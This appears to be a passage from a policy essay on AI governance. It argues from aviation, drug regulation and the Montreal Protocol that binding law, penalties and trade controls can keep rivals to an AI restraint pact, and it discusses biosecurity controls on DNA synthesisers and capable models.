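### When strict rules bring customers

Strict rules can also help an industry grow. In the 1920s, American aviation companies asked for federal regulation because they believed aviation couldn't reach its commercial potential without better safety. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 led to pilot licences and aircraft certificates. Safety rules have since become much stricter, and flying has become far more popular. In 2024, airlines made 40.6 million flights, of which seven ended in fatal accidents.

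Aviation's rules also make cheating expensive. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, and it wanted airlines to be able to use the plane without retraining pilots in simulators, so it played down a new piece of flight-control software. Two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the plane, and Boeing lost an estimated $20 billion. Competition had weakened the checks, but Boeing ended up worse off than if it had been careful.

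Medicines provide a second case. After 1962, American law required drug makers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. When the FDA applied this standard to 3,443 products already on sale, it judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Patients and doctors couldn't have identified all of these by themselves, and companies with good drugs had struggled to show that their products were better than competitors' worthless ones. Approval gave buyers a reason to trust new products and pay high prices for them.

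The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell from about 42 before the law to 16 after it. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and introductions were falling in other countries too. But the industry survived and became one of the most profitable in the world. Customers did not abandon regulated medicine for unregulated products, although many people still buy herbal remedies.

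Safety rules for airlines and drugs mostly protect the customers themselves, and people will pay for that protection. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that starts in a supplier's laboratory, because an antibiotic cures the buyer equally well whichever laboratory designed it, and the risk falls on everybody else.

Proofs that a controller won't overheat a reactor could sell well, since an explosion would hurt the factory's owner. Such proofs may be the best prospect for voluntary adoption. A rule for containing a new organism is more like pollution control, which companies seldom buy to please customers.

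### Changing the payoffs by law

A binding law can make it irrational to break the pact even when constrained AI is less useful. If the restriction lasts 20 years at 6 per cent of the value, *a* is 39 per cent, and breaking the pact in ARIA's game would raise a player's average score from 0.39 to 0.49. A fine or other penalty worth 11 per cent of the top prize would remove the temptation if cheats were certain to be caught. If inspectors caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be 21 per cent.

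The legal penalty must take effect before the race is over, because a player that has won with a superhuman AI may be able to ignore the courts. Law also helps companies trust each other to hold back. A company that would hold back if it were 57 per cent sure its rivals would too can be more confident of this when those rivals face prosecution if they don't.

Very little such law exists for AI in biology. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily when it blocked five worrying uses of Claude by scientists. But governments can act quickly. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, and lifted the controls within three weeks. A company has to follow an order like that even if its competitors are less careful.

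No country can write laws for the whole world, but countries can use trade to spread them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and banned its members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country could no longer profit by refusing to join and selling to the rest. Every country eventually joined. It helped that chemical companies found substitutes at an acceptable price, and that better refrigeration offered no decisive military advantage.

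Advanced AI fits this pattern badly in some respects. A government can count tankers of refrigerant at a port, but an open-weight model crosses the border as data and can't be recalled. A ban on unconstrained AI would have to control the training of new models, which needs large data centres, because it couldn't reliably control the use of existing ones.

Competition between AI systems can't undermine physical safety rules as easily as it can undermine rules inside one company's software. Suppose a chemist uses a downloaded model with no safeguards to design an antibiotic. To sell it, the chemist still needs a factory, trial volunteers and a regulator's approval, and the regulator can apply the same rule whichever AI produced the design.

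This protection depends on the chemist wanting to sell something. A small group that builds a dangerous organism with a secondhand DNA synthesiser doesn't need approval, and neither does a state with a secret weapons programme. For them, the relevant controls are on synthesisers, DNA suppliers and the most capable AI models, and each works only if nearly every supplier follows it.
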